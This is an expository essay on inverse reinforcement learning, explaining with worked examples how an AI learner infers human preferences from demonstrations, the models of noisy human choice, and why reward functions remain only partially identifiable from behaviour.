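# What trajectories tell an AI learner about human values: demonstration, showing and telling, and the limits of inference from behaviour

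## Learning what a person wants from what they do

An AI system can learn what a person wants by watching what the person does. Researchers call the technical version of this task inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Its main difficulty is that the same behaviour can have several explanations. Suppose a driver takes the coast road to work every morning, although the road over the hill is shorter. The driver may like the view, hate steep roads, or never have tried the hill road. A system that sees only the route cannot tell which explanation is right.

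The *learner* is the AI system that tries to infer a person's preferences. The *teacher* is that person, even if, like the driver, they don't mean to teach anything.

The main reason to learn what people want by watching them, rather than by asking, is that they can't always say. Stuart Russell gives this reason in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, where he proposes that machines treat human behaviour as the ultimate source of information about human preferences. Driving is a common example. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses it because a driver trades off many things at once, and it is hard to write down exactly how much each should count. Many people who drive well could not say how many seconds of delay a smoother ride is worth.

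### States, actions and rewards

Researchers usually describe the teacher's situation as a *Markov decision process* (MDP). It has five parts:

- a set of states $S$, the situations the teacher can be in (here, points along the roads);
- a set of actions $A$, such as turning left or going straight on;
- transition probabilities $T(s' \mid s, a)$, the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$;
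- a reward function $R(s, a)$, a rule that gives each step a number;
- a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

"Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action, and not on how the driver got there.

A *trajectory* is a sequence of states and the actions taken in them, $\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots)$. When the teacher produces it and the learner sees it, it is a *demonstration*. Its *return* is the discounted sum of its rewards:

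$$G(\tau) = \sum_{t} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)$$

A *policy* $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return from any starting state.

Suppose the driver loses 1 point for the time spent on each stretch of road and gains 10 for arriving at work, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. The hill road has two stretches, so its return is $-1 + 0.9 \times (-1 + 10) = 7.1$. The coast road has three, so its return is $-1 - 0.9 + 0.81 \times 9$, or about 5.4. A driver who cared only about time would take the hill road.

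So time alone doesn't explain why the driver takes the coast road, but either of two small changes to the reward function does, because each gives the coast road the higher return. If the driver gets 1 extra point for every stretch with a sea view, the coast road's return rises to 8.1. If the driver instead loses 2 more points for every steep stretch, the hill road's return falls to 3.3.

### The inverse problem

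Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for a good policy, whereas inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the reward function from behaviour. Russell (1998) introduced the problem in a three-page extended abstract, *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments*. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, gave it its standard form, which is to extract the reward function from observed behaviour in a Markov decision process (MDP), assuming that the behaviour is optimal for that reward. They handled the case where the learner knows the whole policy, and then the more realistic one where it has only a finite set of trajectories.

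For a finite set of states they proved an exact test. Write $a_1$ for whatever action the policy takes in each state, $P_a$ for the table of transition probabilities under action $a$, and $R$ for the list of rewards, one per state. Let $V$ be the long-run value of each state to someone who sticks to the policy, which is the reward there plus the discounted value of wherever the policy leads next:

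$$V = R + \gamma P_{a_1} V$$

The policy is optimal if and only if, in every state and for every other action $a$,

$$P_a V \leq P_{a_1} V$$

In words, no alternative action may lead anywhere better, on average, than the policy's own action does.

Many reward functions pass this test, including one that is zero everywhere, because it makes every action equally good. To choose among them, Ng and Russell preferred reward functions that put a wide gap between the best action and the next best, and that kept the rewards small. These are sensible ways to break ties, but they don't provide evidence about what the teacher wants.

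Economists independently reached much the same problem. In dynamic discrete choice, an analyst observes people making a series of decisions and infers their preferences. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey both literatures, and Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that the standard models predict identical behaviour under matching assumptions about randomness. Kang also explains that the problem is inverse because the data include states, actions and next states but not rewards.

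### Why not just copy the actions?

A learner could instead imitate the teacher without inferring what the teacher wants. Imitation learning needs enough examples of states and the actions the teacher took in them, but it doesn't have to assume that those actions were good. Imitation may be enough if the surroundings never change and the teacher performs well enough.

The trouble starts when the surroundings change. Suppose the county opens a flat inland road of two stretches, with no view. The returns under the two explanations of the driver are now:

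| What the driver cares about | Coast road | Hill road | New inland road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time and the view | 8.1 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| Time and avoiding steep roads | 5.4 | 3.3 | 7.1 |

The first driver stays on the coast and the second switches. A learner that had copied the left turn would go on turning left for both. A learner with the right reward function would get both right, which is roughly what Ng and Russell had in mind when, in a line that The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) quotes, they called the reward function the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". (A learner with the wrong one of the two reward functions would do no better than the copyist, and for one of the drivers it would do worse.)

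Rawat and Rust describe a real case of this kind. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the rate has varied so little that there is almost no record of how people behave under other rates. Economists estimated car owners' preferences from what they did under the high tax, then used those preferences to calculate what they would do under lower ones. On a larger scale, researchers fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips, and its recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24%.

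The other reason to infer rewards is that the learner may then do better than the teacher. If it knows what the teacher was trying to achieve, it can look for a better way to do it instead of copying the teacher's mistakes. This only works if the learner can recognise those mistakes, and the original formulation didn't allow for any because it assumed that the teacher's behaviour was optimal.

Good performance is also weaker evidence of understanding than it looks. Abbeel and Ng proved that their algorithm performs nearly as well as the expert, judged by the expert's own unknown reward function, even though it may never recover that function. That guarantee is very useful to someone who wants a car that drives like its owner, but less reassuring to an auditor who wants to know what the car has learned about its owner.

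### Doing, showing and telling

So far the learner has watched people going about their business. People also act in order to teach, and *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) explains the difference with the example of a cook and a raw chicken.

A cook alone in the kitchen prepares chicken as efficiently as possible while keeping it away from other food. This is *doing*, or acting for the result. With a novice watching, the same cook might wash their hands thoroughly in front of the novice after handling the raw meat, both to clean them and to signal that raw chicken must not touch the other ingredients. This is *showing*, or acting so that an observer learns. The cook could also say "don't let raw chicken touch anything else", which is *telling*.

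The learner has to guess whether the cook is teaching or just cooking. If the cook scrubs for a full minute for the novice's benefit and the learner takes this for ordinary cooking, it may conclude that the cook puts an enormous value on clean hands, or likes scrubbing. If it takes ordinary cooking for a lesson, it may think the cook's choice of burner was meant to teach something. Telling avoids some of this confusion because a sentence can state a rule in general form, but the novice still has to work out whether the tap handle counts as "anything else".

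Most inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) methods assume that a person is only trying to do the task. Ho and colleagues found in experiments that people act differently when they are trying to show someone else how to do it, so the assumption is sometimes false when the teacher is trying hardest to help.

### What it means to call a value a reward function

In Noema's *Human-Compatible AI*, Russell blames some of the confusion about AI and human values on the word "value" having both an everyday and a technical meaning. Values in the everyday sense help people through moral dilemmas. The technical sense is close to utility and covers how desirable anything is, "from pizza to paradise". Russell means the technical sense and would rather say "preferences".

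Much of the field also uses preferences in place of values, often without saying so. For *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that 79% never define or describe values, while 82% use preferences as a stand-in. The sample leans towards preferences because they collected it from papers citing four well-known works on training models with human feedback, but the practice is clearly common.

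What does a reward function commit one to? Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked this out exactly. They start from a person's preferences between histories (sequences of observations and actions) and between gambles over histories. A reward function and a discount can represent those preferences if and only if five conditions hold:

1. *Completeness.* The person can rank any two options, or is indifferent between them.
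2. *Transitivity.* The rankings never go round in a circle.
3. *Independence.* Someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin flip between apple and chocolate to the same flip between banana and chocolate.
4. *Continuity.* For any middling option, some gamble between a better one and a worse one is exactly as good.
5. *Temporal indifference.* Putting the same step in front of two histories scales the strength of the preference between them by that step's discount, and does nothing else.

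When all five hold, the value of a step $t$ followed by a history $h$ is the reward for the step plus the discounted value of the history, or $u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$.

The fifth condition is easy to break. Say someone would rather stay home tonight than go out, but has promised a friend to go. The promise is an earlier step, and it reverses the ranking of the two evenings, which a discount can't do. Including the promise in the description of every later state fixes this, but only if someone thinks to do it. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) warns users of IRL that a reward function may describe a person's preferences badly unless those preferences meet conditions of this kind.

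Many philosophers reject completeness, the assumption that a person comparing two options either prefers one or is indifferent between them. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) ask how anyone would measure a walk on the beach and breakfast on a common scale. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) give a harder case in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, where someone must choose between staying in a democracy, at severe risk of poverty, and emigrating to a country with material security but no political freedom. That person may have no preference and yet not be indifferent, which a single number per step cannot record.

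This is one part of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' objection to reward functions as a model of values. Another is that people's judgments depend on context. When people judge how well a reply follows instructions, they apply the standards for that kind of reply, so a reward function fitted to their judgments is a poor guide to what they want elsewhere in their lives. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values as they go along, so there may be no finished list of preferences for the learner to uncover.

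There is some evidence that people's preferences change over time. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney, and repeated six of the comparisons in every session. Among the 404 people who completed at least three sessions, answers to a repeated comparison changed between 6 and 20% of the time on average, more often where the choice involved more trade-offs. Some of that is presumably inattention, but some participants seem to have changed how they decided, for instance by taking fewer factors into account over time. The usual model in IRL assumes a *noisily rational* person, who has fixed preferences and picks better options more often than worse ones, so it would treat inattention and real change alike as noise. If the change is real, then until someone decides which of the person's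 preferences should count, it isn't settled what an aligned system should aim at, as *Constructive Alignment* (2026) points out, and more observation alone wouldn't settle it.

The usual reply is that a reward function is a working model, and using one doesn't require believing that people have one in their heads. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) treats a person's "true reward function" in this way, as a useful abstraction, and expects a permanent gap between it and anything a learner recovers. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept much of this reply. In narrow settings such as buying groceries or planning a trip, people are generally willing to weigh quality against cost or time against comfort, so a reward function can work well enough. The driver on the coast road is in such a setting, but someone deciding whether to emigrate is not.

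Replacing reward functions with something richer also makes the learner's job harder. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of a shopper who buys ten apples and then two oranges. If the learner may consider any utility function over whole sequences, it can't rule out that the shopper wanted to buy exactly ten apples and then two oranges. So a trajectory probably leaves at least as much open about values in the fuller sense as it does about a reward function.

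### The questions in practice

A person who has to convey preferences through their actions, or an auditor who has to judge how much the learner understood, first needs to know what the learner should believe after seeing a single trajectory, and how firmly. They also need to know what would remain uncertain even if the teacher behaved exactly as the learner assumes. Real teachers don't behave that way, so the learner also has to tell a preference from a mistake.

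A teacher who knows that someone is watching will act differently, and has to choose what to demonstrate and where. The learner has to decide whether to assume that the teacher is teaching at all. The teacher also has to work out which things are easier to explain than to demonstrate. Developers of language models face a similar choice when they decide whether to train on examples of good behaviour or on explanations of it. Even after all this, the learner will still have got something wrong, and someone has to find the mistake.

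## How a learner turns a trajectory into a belief about preferences

A person walks across a park between two gates, which are connected by two equally long routes, one over a lawn and one along a pavement. The learner, a robot that will soon run errands in the park, watches and has to work out whether this person finds walking on the grass acceptable.

If the walker crosses the lawn, the robot has fairly good evidence that they don't mind grass. Walking along the pavement is weaker evidence that they do mind, because someone with no objection to grass would still take the pavement about half the time. The robot can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much each route should change its belief.

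### One walk across the park

The calculation starts from a list of candidate reward functions. In this example there are two. One treats grass and pavement alike, and the other subtracts points for walking on grass. Each candidate has a *prior*, which is its probability before the learner sees anything. Here both priors can be one half.

The learner also needs a *likelihood*, the probability of each trajectory if a given candidate is true. Suppose these are the probabilities:

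| | Crosses the lawn | Keeps to the pavement |
|---|---|---|
| Grass is acceptable | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Grass is not acceptable | 0.05 | 0.95 |

The 0.05 allows for lapses, such as a walker who is looking at their phone. Bayes' rule then gives the *posterior*, the probability of a reward function $R$ after the learner has seen the trajectory $\tau$:

$$P(R \mid \tau) = \frac{P(\tau \mid R)\,P(R)}{\sum_{R'} P(\tau \mid R')\,P(R')}$$

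If the walker crosses the lawn, the probability that grass is acceptable rises from 0.5 to $0.25 / (0.25 + 0.025)$, or 0.91. If the walker keeps to the pavement, it falls to $0.25 / (0.25 + 0.475)$, or 0.34. A walk over the grass multiplies the odds that grass is acceptable by 10, and a pavement walk divides them by 1.9, so it takes between three and four pavement walks to cancel one walk over the grass.

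Information theory lets us measure how much the learner has found out. Even odds between two candidates amount to 1 bit of uncertainty, the same as a coin toss. After a grass walk 0.44 bits remain, and after a pavement walk 0.93. Before the walk, the learner gives grass a probability of 0.275 and pavement 0.725, so it expects about 0.79 bits to remain. One walk therefore removes about 0.21 bits on average, but a pavement walk removes only about 0.07.

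### More than two candidates

Real problems have far more than two candidates. In 2007, Ramachandran and Amir's *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* set up the calculation for every possible assignment of rewards to states, so that the learner would end with a probability distribution instead of a single answer. There are too many candidates to sum over, so the algorithm moves between neighbouring candidates, comparing them as it goes, and spends more of its time where the posterior is high. Each comparison needs only the ratio of two probabilities, so the sum in the denominator of Bayes' rule cancels out.

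Luck drops out too. The chance that the world responded as it did to the teacher's actions is the same under every candidate, so, as *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the transition probabilities cancel. (A learner may still need them to work out which actions were good ones.)

The prior matters most when there is little data. Ramachandran and Amir suggest different priors for different problems. If a few states are goals and the rest hardly matter, the prior should favour rewards near the top or bottom of the range. In an adventure game, it should favour similar rewards in similar situations, since once the player has the treasure, for example, it makes no difference whether a door is locked. They also showed that Ng and Russell's original algorithm, which breaks ties in favour of small rewards, amounts to picking the most probable reward function under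 one particular prior, although Ng and Russell hadn't presented the tie-break as a prior.

Ramachandran and Amir proved that a learner that can't find out more does best, on average, by acting optimally for the mean of the candidate reward functions, weighted by their posterior probabilities. Suppose walking on the grass loses the robot $c$ points if it is unacceptable. The expected loss is $0.66c$ after the robot sees one pavement walk and $0.09c$ after it sees one grass walk. The robot should cross the lawn whenever doing so gains it more than the expected loss, even if the lawn is probably off limits.

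### Three models of the teacher

The 0.95 in the table was an assumption. In practice the learner gets such numbers from a model of how people choose, and three models are common.

An *optimal* teacher always takes a best action. Write $Q^*(s,a)$ for the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards, and $A^*(s)$ for the set of actions with the highest $Q^*$. If the teacher breaks ties at random, then

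$$P(a \mid s, R) = \begin{cases} 1/|A^*(s)| & \text{if } a \in A^*(s) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If a learner assigns zero probability to a walker stepping on grass they dislike, one stray step makes it certain that the walker finds grass acceptable, and no number of later pavement walks can change that belief.

A *noisily rational* teacher takes better actions more often:

$$P(a \mid s, R) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, Q^*(s,a)\big)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\big(\beta\, Q^*(s,a')\big)}$$

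The likelihood of a trajectory is the product of these probabilities over its steps. Some researchers apply the same rule to whole trajectories instead, with the return in place of $Q^*$. The number $\beta$ measures how reliably the teacher picks the better option, and $1/\beta$ is the *temperature*, a name from physics, where heat means disorder. (Papers differ in their labels. Ho and colleagues use a parameter $\lambda$ that they call an inverse temperature, but the choices become more random as it grows, so it is really the temperature.)

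In the park, a walker who loses $c$ points by crossing the grass keeps to the pavement with probability $1/(1+e^{-\beta c})$. This is 0.95 when $\beta c$ is about 2.94. Holding $c$ fixed and changing $\beta$ gives:

| Value of $\beta$ | Chance that a walker who dislikes grass avoids it | "Acceptable" after a grass walk | "Acceptable" after a pavement walk | Average bits per walk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
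| Zero | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Half the original | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.38 | 0.08 |
| Original | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.31 |

A learner gets no information about preferences from a walker who chooses at random. Even a perfectly reliable walker gives it less than a third of a bit, because a walk on the pavement is ambiguous however carefully the person chooses.

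*PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves a lower bound on the information a learner can expect from one more demonstration. Suppose the learner's policy may well be about right everywhere, but the learner still gives some probability to a mistake that loses more than $\epsilon$ in value in one state. Then there is a state where watching the expert once more yields at least a certain amount of information on average. This minimum contains the factor $(1 - e^{-\beta(1-\gamma)\epsilon})^2$, so it is zero for an expert who acts at random. With four actions and a hundred states, it is less than a hundred-thousandth of a bit, so the theorem guarantees that the learner can still learn something, but not that it will learn quickly.

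Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, derive the exponential formula for choice probabilities from a person who settles for "good enough". If we fix how far the person falls short of the best option on average and assume nothing else about their choices, the formula follows. A larger shortfall means a smaller $\beta$. Kang points out that economists explain the same choices differently. They assume that people pick the best option every time, but have passing private reasons that the observer can't see. For example, a walker who dislikes grass may cross it to avoid someone on the pavement.

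One $\beta$ per person may also be too few. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) gives each feature of the task its own $\beta$, which represents how much care the person takes over that feature. If someone watches out for grass but pays no attention to puddles, a learner can infer a lot from their walks about their preferences on grass, but hardly anything about their preferences on puddles.

The noisily rational teacher has an odd feature, which is that they choose noisily now but value each action as if they will choose perfectly from then on. A *maximum-causal-entropy* teacher doesn't have it. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, derived this model by looking for the most random behaviour that still matches the demonstrations on average, in features such as the distance walked on grass. With a discount and a temperature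 included, it is:

$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s')$$

$$V(s) = \frac{1}{\beta} \log \sum_a \exp\big(\beta\, Q(s,a)\big), \qquad P(a \mid s, R) = \exp\big(\beta\,(Q(s,a) - V(s))\big)$$

The formula for $V$ is a softened maximum. It is at least the value of the best action and exceeds it by at most $\log |A| / \beta$, where $|A|$ is the number of actions. Replacing it with an ordinary maximum gives the values for an optimal teacher. The softening adds more to the value of places with several good actions, so the model predicts that people will head for them slightly more often.

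"Causal" means that the teacher can't act on things that haven't happened yet. Suppose a commuter can take a train with a guaranteed return of 2, or a bus whose return is 4 if it runs on time and 0 if it doesn't, with equal chances. Both average 2, so with $\beta = 1$ the causal model gives each a probability of 0.5. An older maximum-entropy method weights each outcome by the exponential of its return before averaging, which gives the bus a probability of $27.8/(27.8 + 7.4)$, or 79%. This amounts to assuming that the commuter has some control over whether the bus is late. If an indifferent commuter took the bus only half the time, a learner using this method would wrongly infer that they dislike buses.

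Ziebart and colleagues tested their causal model on five imperfect demonstrations of hovering a simulated helicopter. A method that assumed optimal flying did badly, because no cost function made flights like these optimal. The causal model allowed for imperfection, and the controller built from its cost function hovered at least as well as the demonstrations did.

### Ten walks from habit

If the walker takes the pavement ten times, and each choice is independent, the factors multiply. The odds against "acceptable" grow by a factor of $1.9^{10}$, about 600, and the probability that grass is acceptable falls below 0.2%.

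That depends on the walks being independent once the person's preferences are fixed. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, explicitly assume that the person doesn't consider earlier demonstrations when giving a new one. Someone walking to work doesn't behave like that. If the walker chose a route once and has repeated it without thinking since, the ten walks are evidence of only one choice, and the odds change by a factor of 1.9.

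Even a small chance of habit greatly reduces the larger figure. If the learner assigns a probability of one in ten to the last nine walks merely repeating the first, the ten walks multiply the odds by about 12. If that probability is one in two, the walks multiply the odds by about 3.

People make some allowance for habit when they watch each other. Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2016), in *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind*, showed participants someone taking the same route home either twice or eight times, and then opened a shortcut. After two repetitions, 94% expected the person to take the shortcut, and after eight, 86% did. That allowance is probably too small, because the paper also cites work on virtual mazes in which, after nine repetitions, most people missed half of the shortcuts that later became available.

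### What else could the person have done?

If there is a fence around the lawn, the walker still takes the pavement, but now with probability 1 whether or not they mind grass. The two likelihoods are equal, so the belief stays at 0.5. A trajectory is evidence about preferences only to the extent that the person could have done something else, and would have done so if they had wanted something different.

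Small children seem to understand this. *The Child as Econometrician* (Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) analysed an experiment in which three- and four-year-olds watched a squirrel puppet take five red discs out of a box of toys. The children then chose which of three toys the squirrel liked. They did this twice, with different toys the second time.

| Share of the box that was the chosen toy | Times the children picked that toy, out of 2 |
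|---|---|
| 100% | 0.96 |
| 50% | 1.29 |
| 18% | 1.67 |

The squirrel took five red discs each time, but this is stronger evidence that it prefers them when most of the box is blue flowers. A noisily rational choice model with one adjustable setting fitted these averages closely. Its predictions differed slightly from the children's responses for the box that held only discs. In the model, taking discs from that box gives no evidence of a preference, whereas the children leaned slightly towards the disc, possibly by chance. But the model fitted better when Lucas and colleagues added an unseen option, such as leaving the toys alone, so the children may have been right that the squirrel didn't have to take anything.

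### Other behaviour as choice

Jeon and colleagues turned this into a general recipe, which they call *reward-rational choice*. To interpret anything a person does, first list the options $C$ they were choosing from. Then say which trajectory each option $c$ stands for, and write it $\psi(c)$. This second step is called *grounding*, and it lets the learner compare things that have no reward of their own, such as pressing a button. The noisily rational formula does the rest, with $G_R$ for the return under reward function $R$:

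$$P(c \mid R, C) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, G_R(\psi(c))\big)}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp\big(\beta\, G_R(\psi(c'))\big)}$$

| What the person does | The options | What each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrates a task | Every trajectory they could have produced | Itself |
| Compares two trajectories | Those two | Itself |
| Pushes a robot arm | Every push they could have given | The robot's path, bent smoothly to fit the push |
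| Switches a machine off | Switching it off, or leaving it on | Stopping where it is, or carrying on as planned |
| Praises or scolds | Praise or scolding | What the machine did, or what the person had expected of it |

Suppose the robot sets off across the lawn and its owner switches it off. The owner could have left it alone, so they apparently prefer a robot standing idle on the grass to one that finishes its errand that way. The learner can use this comparison of two trajectories in Bayes' rule like any other. But it can't tell from the comparison what was wrong with the errand, which might have been the grass, the speed or the destination. It also has to assume that the owner knew where the robot was going.

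The recipe also covers behaviour that nobody saw. In an example that Jeon and colleagues take from earlier work, a robot can reach its goal by a paved path or across a spotless carpet. People who didn't mind walking on the carpet would have left marks, so the robot can infer that it should keep off too. By the same reasoning, an unworn lawn between two busy gates may be better evidence that people avoid the grass than one walk along the pavement.

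Because all the evidence is in the same form, a learner can combine different kinds by multiplying their likelihoods, again assuming they are independent. Mehta and Losey (2022) describe this for robot arms in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*. The learner can also use the formula to work out which kind of evidence would be most informative. A choice between two trajectories conveys at most 1 bit, whereas a demonstration can convey more because it picks out one trajectory from a great many. In simulations by Jeon and colleagues, it was better to ask for demonstrations early on and comparisons later, for fine-tuning.

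### When the learner has the options wrong

In a comparison, the learner offers the options, but in a demonstration it has to guess what the alternatives were. Mehta and Losey, for instance, have the robot generate alternatives by slightly altering the path the person showed it, and assume that the person's version was better than all of them.

Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, studied what happens when a robot is wrong about which options a person was choosing from. In their example, a shopper buys an expensive bag of peanuts in flashy packaging because they never noticed a cheaper, larger bag in dull packaging. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will conclude that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

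Suppose the walker in the park dislikes grass, but workmen have dug up the pavement, leaving only a short stretch of grass and one three times as long. The walker takes the short stretch. A learner that knows these were the options lowers its probability for "acceptable" to about 0.33, but one that doesn't know about the workmen thinks the walker turned down a usable pavement and raises it to 0.91.

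Freedman and colleagues simulated people and robots in small grid worlds containing a goal and patches of lava. The robot's list of the person's options differed from the real one, and they measured how much reward the robot lost compared with one that knew the real options. Losses were largest when the robot's list left out some of the person's real options and included the best option, which the person did not have. The average loss was then about 2.1, and the worst was nearly 25. In this situation, the person's choice can be the worst option on the robot's list, so the robot learns the opposite of the truth. When the robot's list contained all of the person's real options plus some imaginary ones, including the best, the average loss was only about 0.2.

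Other errors did no harm on average. If the person would make the same choice from either list, and each list is as likely to be the person's as the robot's, the expected loss is zero, because the reverse of each harmful mix-up helps by the same amount. For these reasons Freedman and colleagues suggest erring towards a list that is too long.

That advice needs some care. They drew most of their option sets at random, and their two most lifelike cases both involve a list that is too long. One is the peanut case. In the other, a simulated person considers only routes that end at the goal, while the robot also considers a route that avoids the lava but never gets there. The robot took the person's trip through the lava as a choice over that safer route, and did noticeably worse as a result. The fenced lawn is similar, because a robot that can't see the fence counts every pavement walk as a choice.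 In the dug-up park, adding the long stretch of grass to the robot's list helps, but only brings 0.91 down to 0.87, because the imaginary pavement is still on the list.

A learner can detect one kind of error by itself. If the person does something that wasn't on its list of options, the list is wrong, and Freedman and colleagues would have the robot fall back on some safe behaviour. Another approach avoids a hand-written model of human choice. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a system on examples of behaviour paired with the rewards behind it. This can also handle people who plan badly, but someone has to know the rewards in the training examples. Freedman and colleagues also propose checking the options with the person, which would often be simpler. In the park, the robot could ask whether the pavement was open.

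## What remains undetermined when the person acts as the learner assumes

A learner that watches one person in the same surroundings can't work out their reward function, because different reward functions can produce exactly the same behaviour. Rawat and Rust call this the identification problem. Too little data or a wrong list of the person's options can easily make the learner misjudge what they want, but the identification problem remains even when the learner can watch for as long as it likes, knows every option and where each one leads, and has a correct model of how the person chooses.

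In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) worked out what remains undetermined for the most common kinds of data. They treat a kind of data as a function $f$ that takes a reward function and returns everything the learner would see, given unlimited time, if the person had that reward function. Two reward functions belong to the same group if $f$ returns the same data for both. The learner can find the right group but can't narrow it down further. The reward function is *identifiable* if every group has a single member, and only *partially identifiable* otherwise.

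A large group may do no harm. Let $g(R)$ be whatever someone wants to compute from the reward function, such as the best route to work. The data are good enough for that purpose if

$$f(R_1) = f(R_2) \implies g(R_1) = g(R_2)$$

All members of a group must lead to the same answer. An auditor needs $R$ itself, so for that purpose each group must have only one member.

### One trip with several explanations

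Someone at A can either stay at home or take a train to B and then another to Goal. Staying at home ends the day, and so does reaching Goal. The discount is 0.9, and these are two of the reward functions the person might have:

| Step | Goal-only reward | Split reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 4 | 4 |
| Travel from A to B | 0 | 4.5 |
| Travel from B to Goal | 10 | 5 |

With the goal-only reward, the return from the trip is $0 + 0.9 \times 10 = 9$. With the split reward it is $4.5 + 0.9 \times 5$, which is also 9. The trip beats staying at home by 5 points in both cases, so an optimal traveller always goes, and a noisily rational one goes equally often under either reward function. The learner therefore can't tell by watching them travel whether they like B for itself, as with the split reward, or are there only to change trains, as with the goal-only reward.

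The split reward comes from the goal-only reward by *potential shaping*, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999. Each state $s$ gets a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, which must be zero in any state where things end. A step then gains the discounted potential of the state it reaches and loses the potential of the state it leaves:

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

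Here B has a potential of 5, and every other state has 0. Arriving at B gains $0.9 \times 5 = 4.5$ points. Leaving B loses 5 points, but one step later, when 5 points count for only 4.5, so the gain and the loss cancel. The same happens along every trajectory, and all that remains is the potential of the state where it began:

$$G'(\tau) = G(\tau) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Shaping raises or lowers the value of every option a person has in a given state by the same amount, because all of those options start from that state. It therefore doesn't change which one they choose.

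In a world with 100 states and four actions in each, a reward function that depends on the state and the action has 400 unknown numbers. A noisily rational person's behaviour provides four probabilities per state, but these must add up to 1, so only 300 of them are independent. The missing 100 numbers are the potentials, one for each state. Kang credits the economists Magnac and Thesmar with proving in 2002 that, in this model, essentially nothing else is missing. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) explains that changing the potentials therefore leaves the likelihood of the behaviour unchanged, so an algorithm that fits rewards to behaviour cannot use the data to choose between the resulting reward functions.

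One member of each group is easy to find. According to van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, the logarithm of the person's choice probabilities works as a reward function. If $\beta$ is 1, the traveller goes to B about 148 times for every time they stay at home, so the probabilities are 0.9933 and 0.0067, and their logarithms are $-0.007$ and $-5.007$. At B there is only one possible action, so its probability is 1 and its logarithm is 0. These three numbers predict the person's behaviour perfectly and correctly put the trip 5 points ahead of staying at home. But they give no points for reaching Goal, which may be the only thing the person wants.

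### When the line closes

The differences within a group start to matter when the surroundings change. Suppose the line from B to Goal closes, so anyone who travels to B gets stuck there. Under the goal-only reward, the trip is now worth nothing, and staying at home for 4 points is better. Under the split reward, arriving at B still earns 4.5. If the person's true reward is goal-only and the learner has settled on the split reward, it may send them to B, where they gain nothing.

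Whether it does so depends on the reward it assigns to being stuck. Under the shaping formula, each step spent waiting at B loses $5 - 0.9 \times 5 = 0.5$ points. With discounting, an endless wait loses 5 points in total, or 4.5 as seen from A, which exactly cancels the reward for arriving. So a learner that had extended the split reward in this way would tell the person to stay at home. But nobody had to wait at B while the trains were running, so the data contain nothing about what waiting is worth, and a learner that assumes it is worth zero gets it wrong.

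The two rewards would still agree after the closure if there had always been a taxi from B. Suppose the taxi ride is worth 6 points with the goal-only reward, because it costs more than the train. A noisily rational traveller takes it now and then, and the learner sees how often. After shaping, the ride is worth $6 - 5 = 1$. When the line closes, the trip by taxi returns $0.9 \times 6 = 5.4$ with the goal-only reward and $4.5 + 0.9 \times 1 = 5.4$ with the split reward, so the person should go under either reward.

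van der Laan and colleagues prove the general result. All the reward functions in a group agree on how much better one policy is than another, as long as each action still leads where it used to and the discount stays the same. This lets an analyst predict what people will do when a platform drops one of its options, for example, without ever finding out their true reward function. It doesn't cover an option that starts to lead somewhere else. It doesn't cover a change of discount either. If the learner planned the trip with a discount of 0.3, the trip would return 3 with the goal-only reward and 6 with the split reward, and staying at home, at 4, would lie between them.

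### Outcomes that depend on chance

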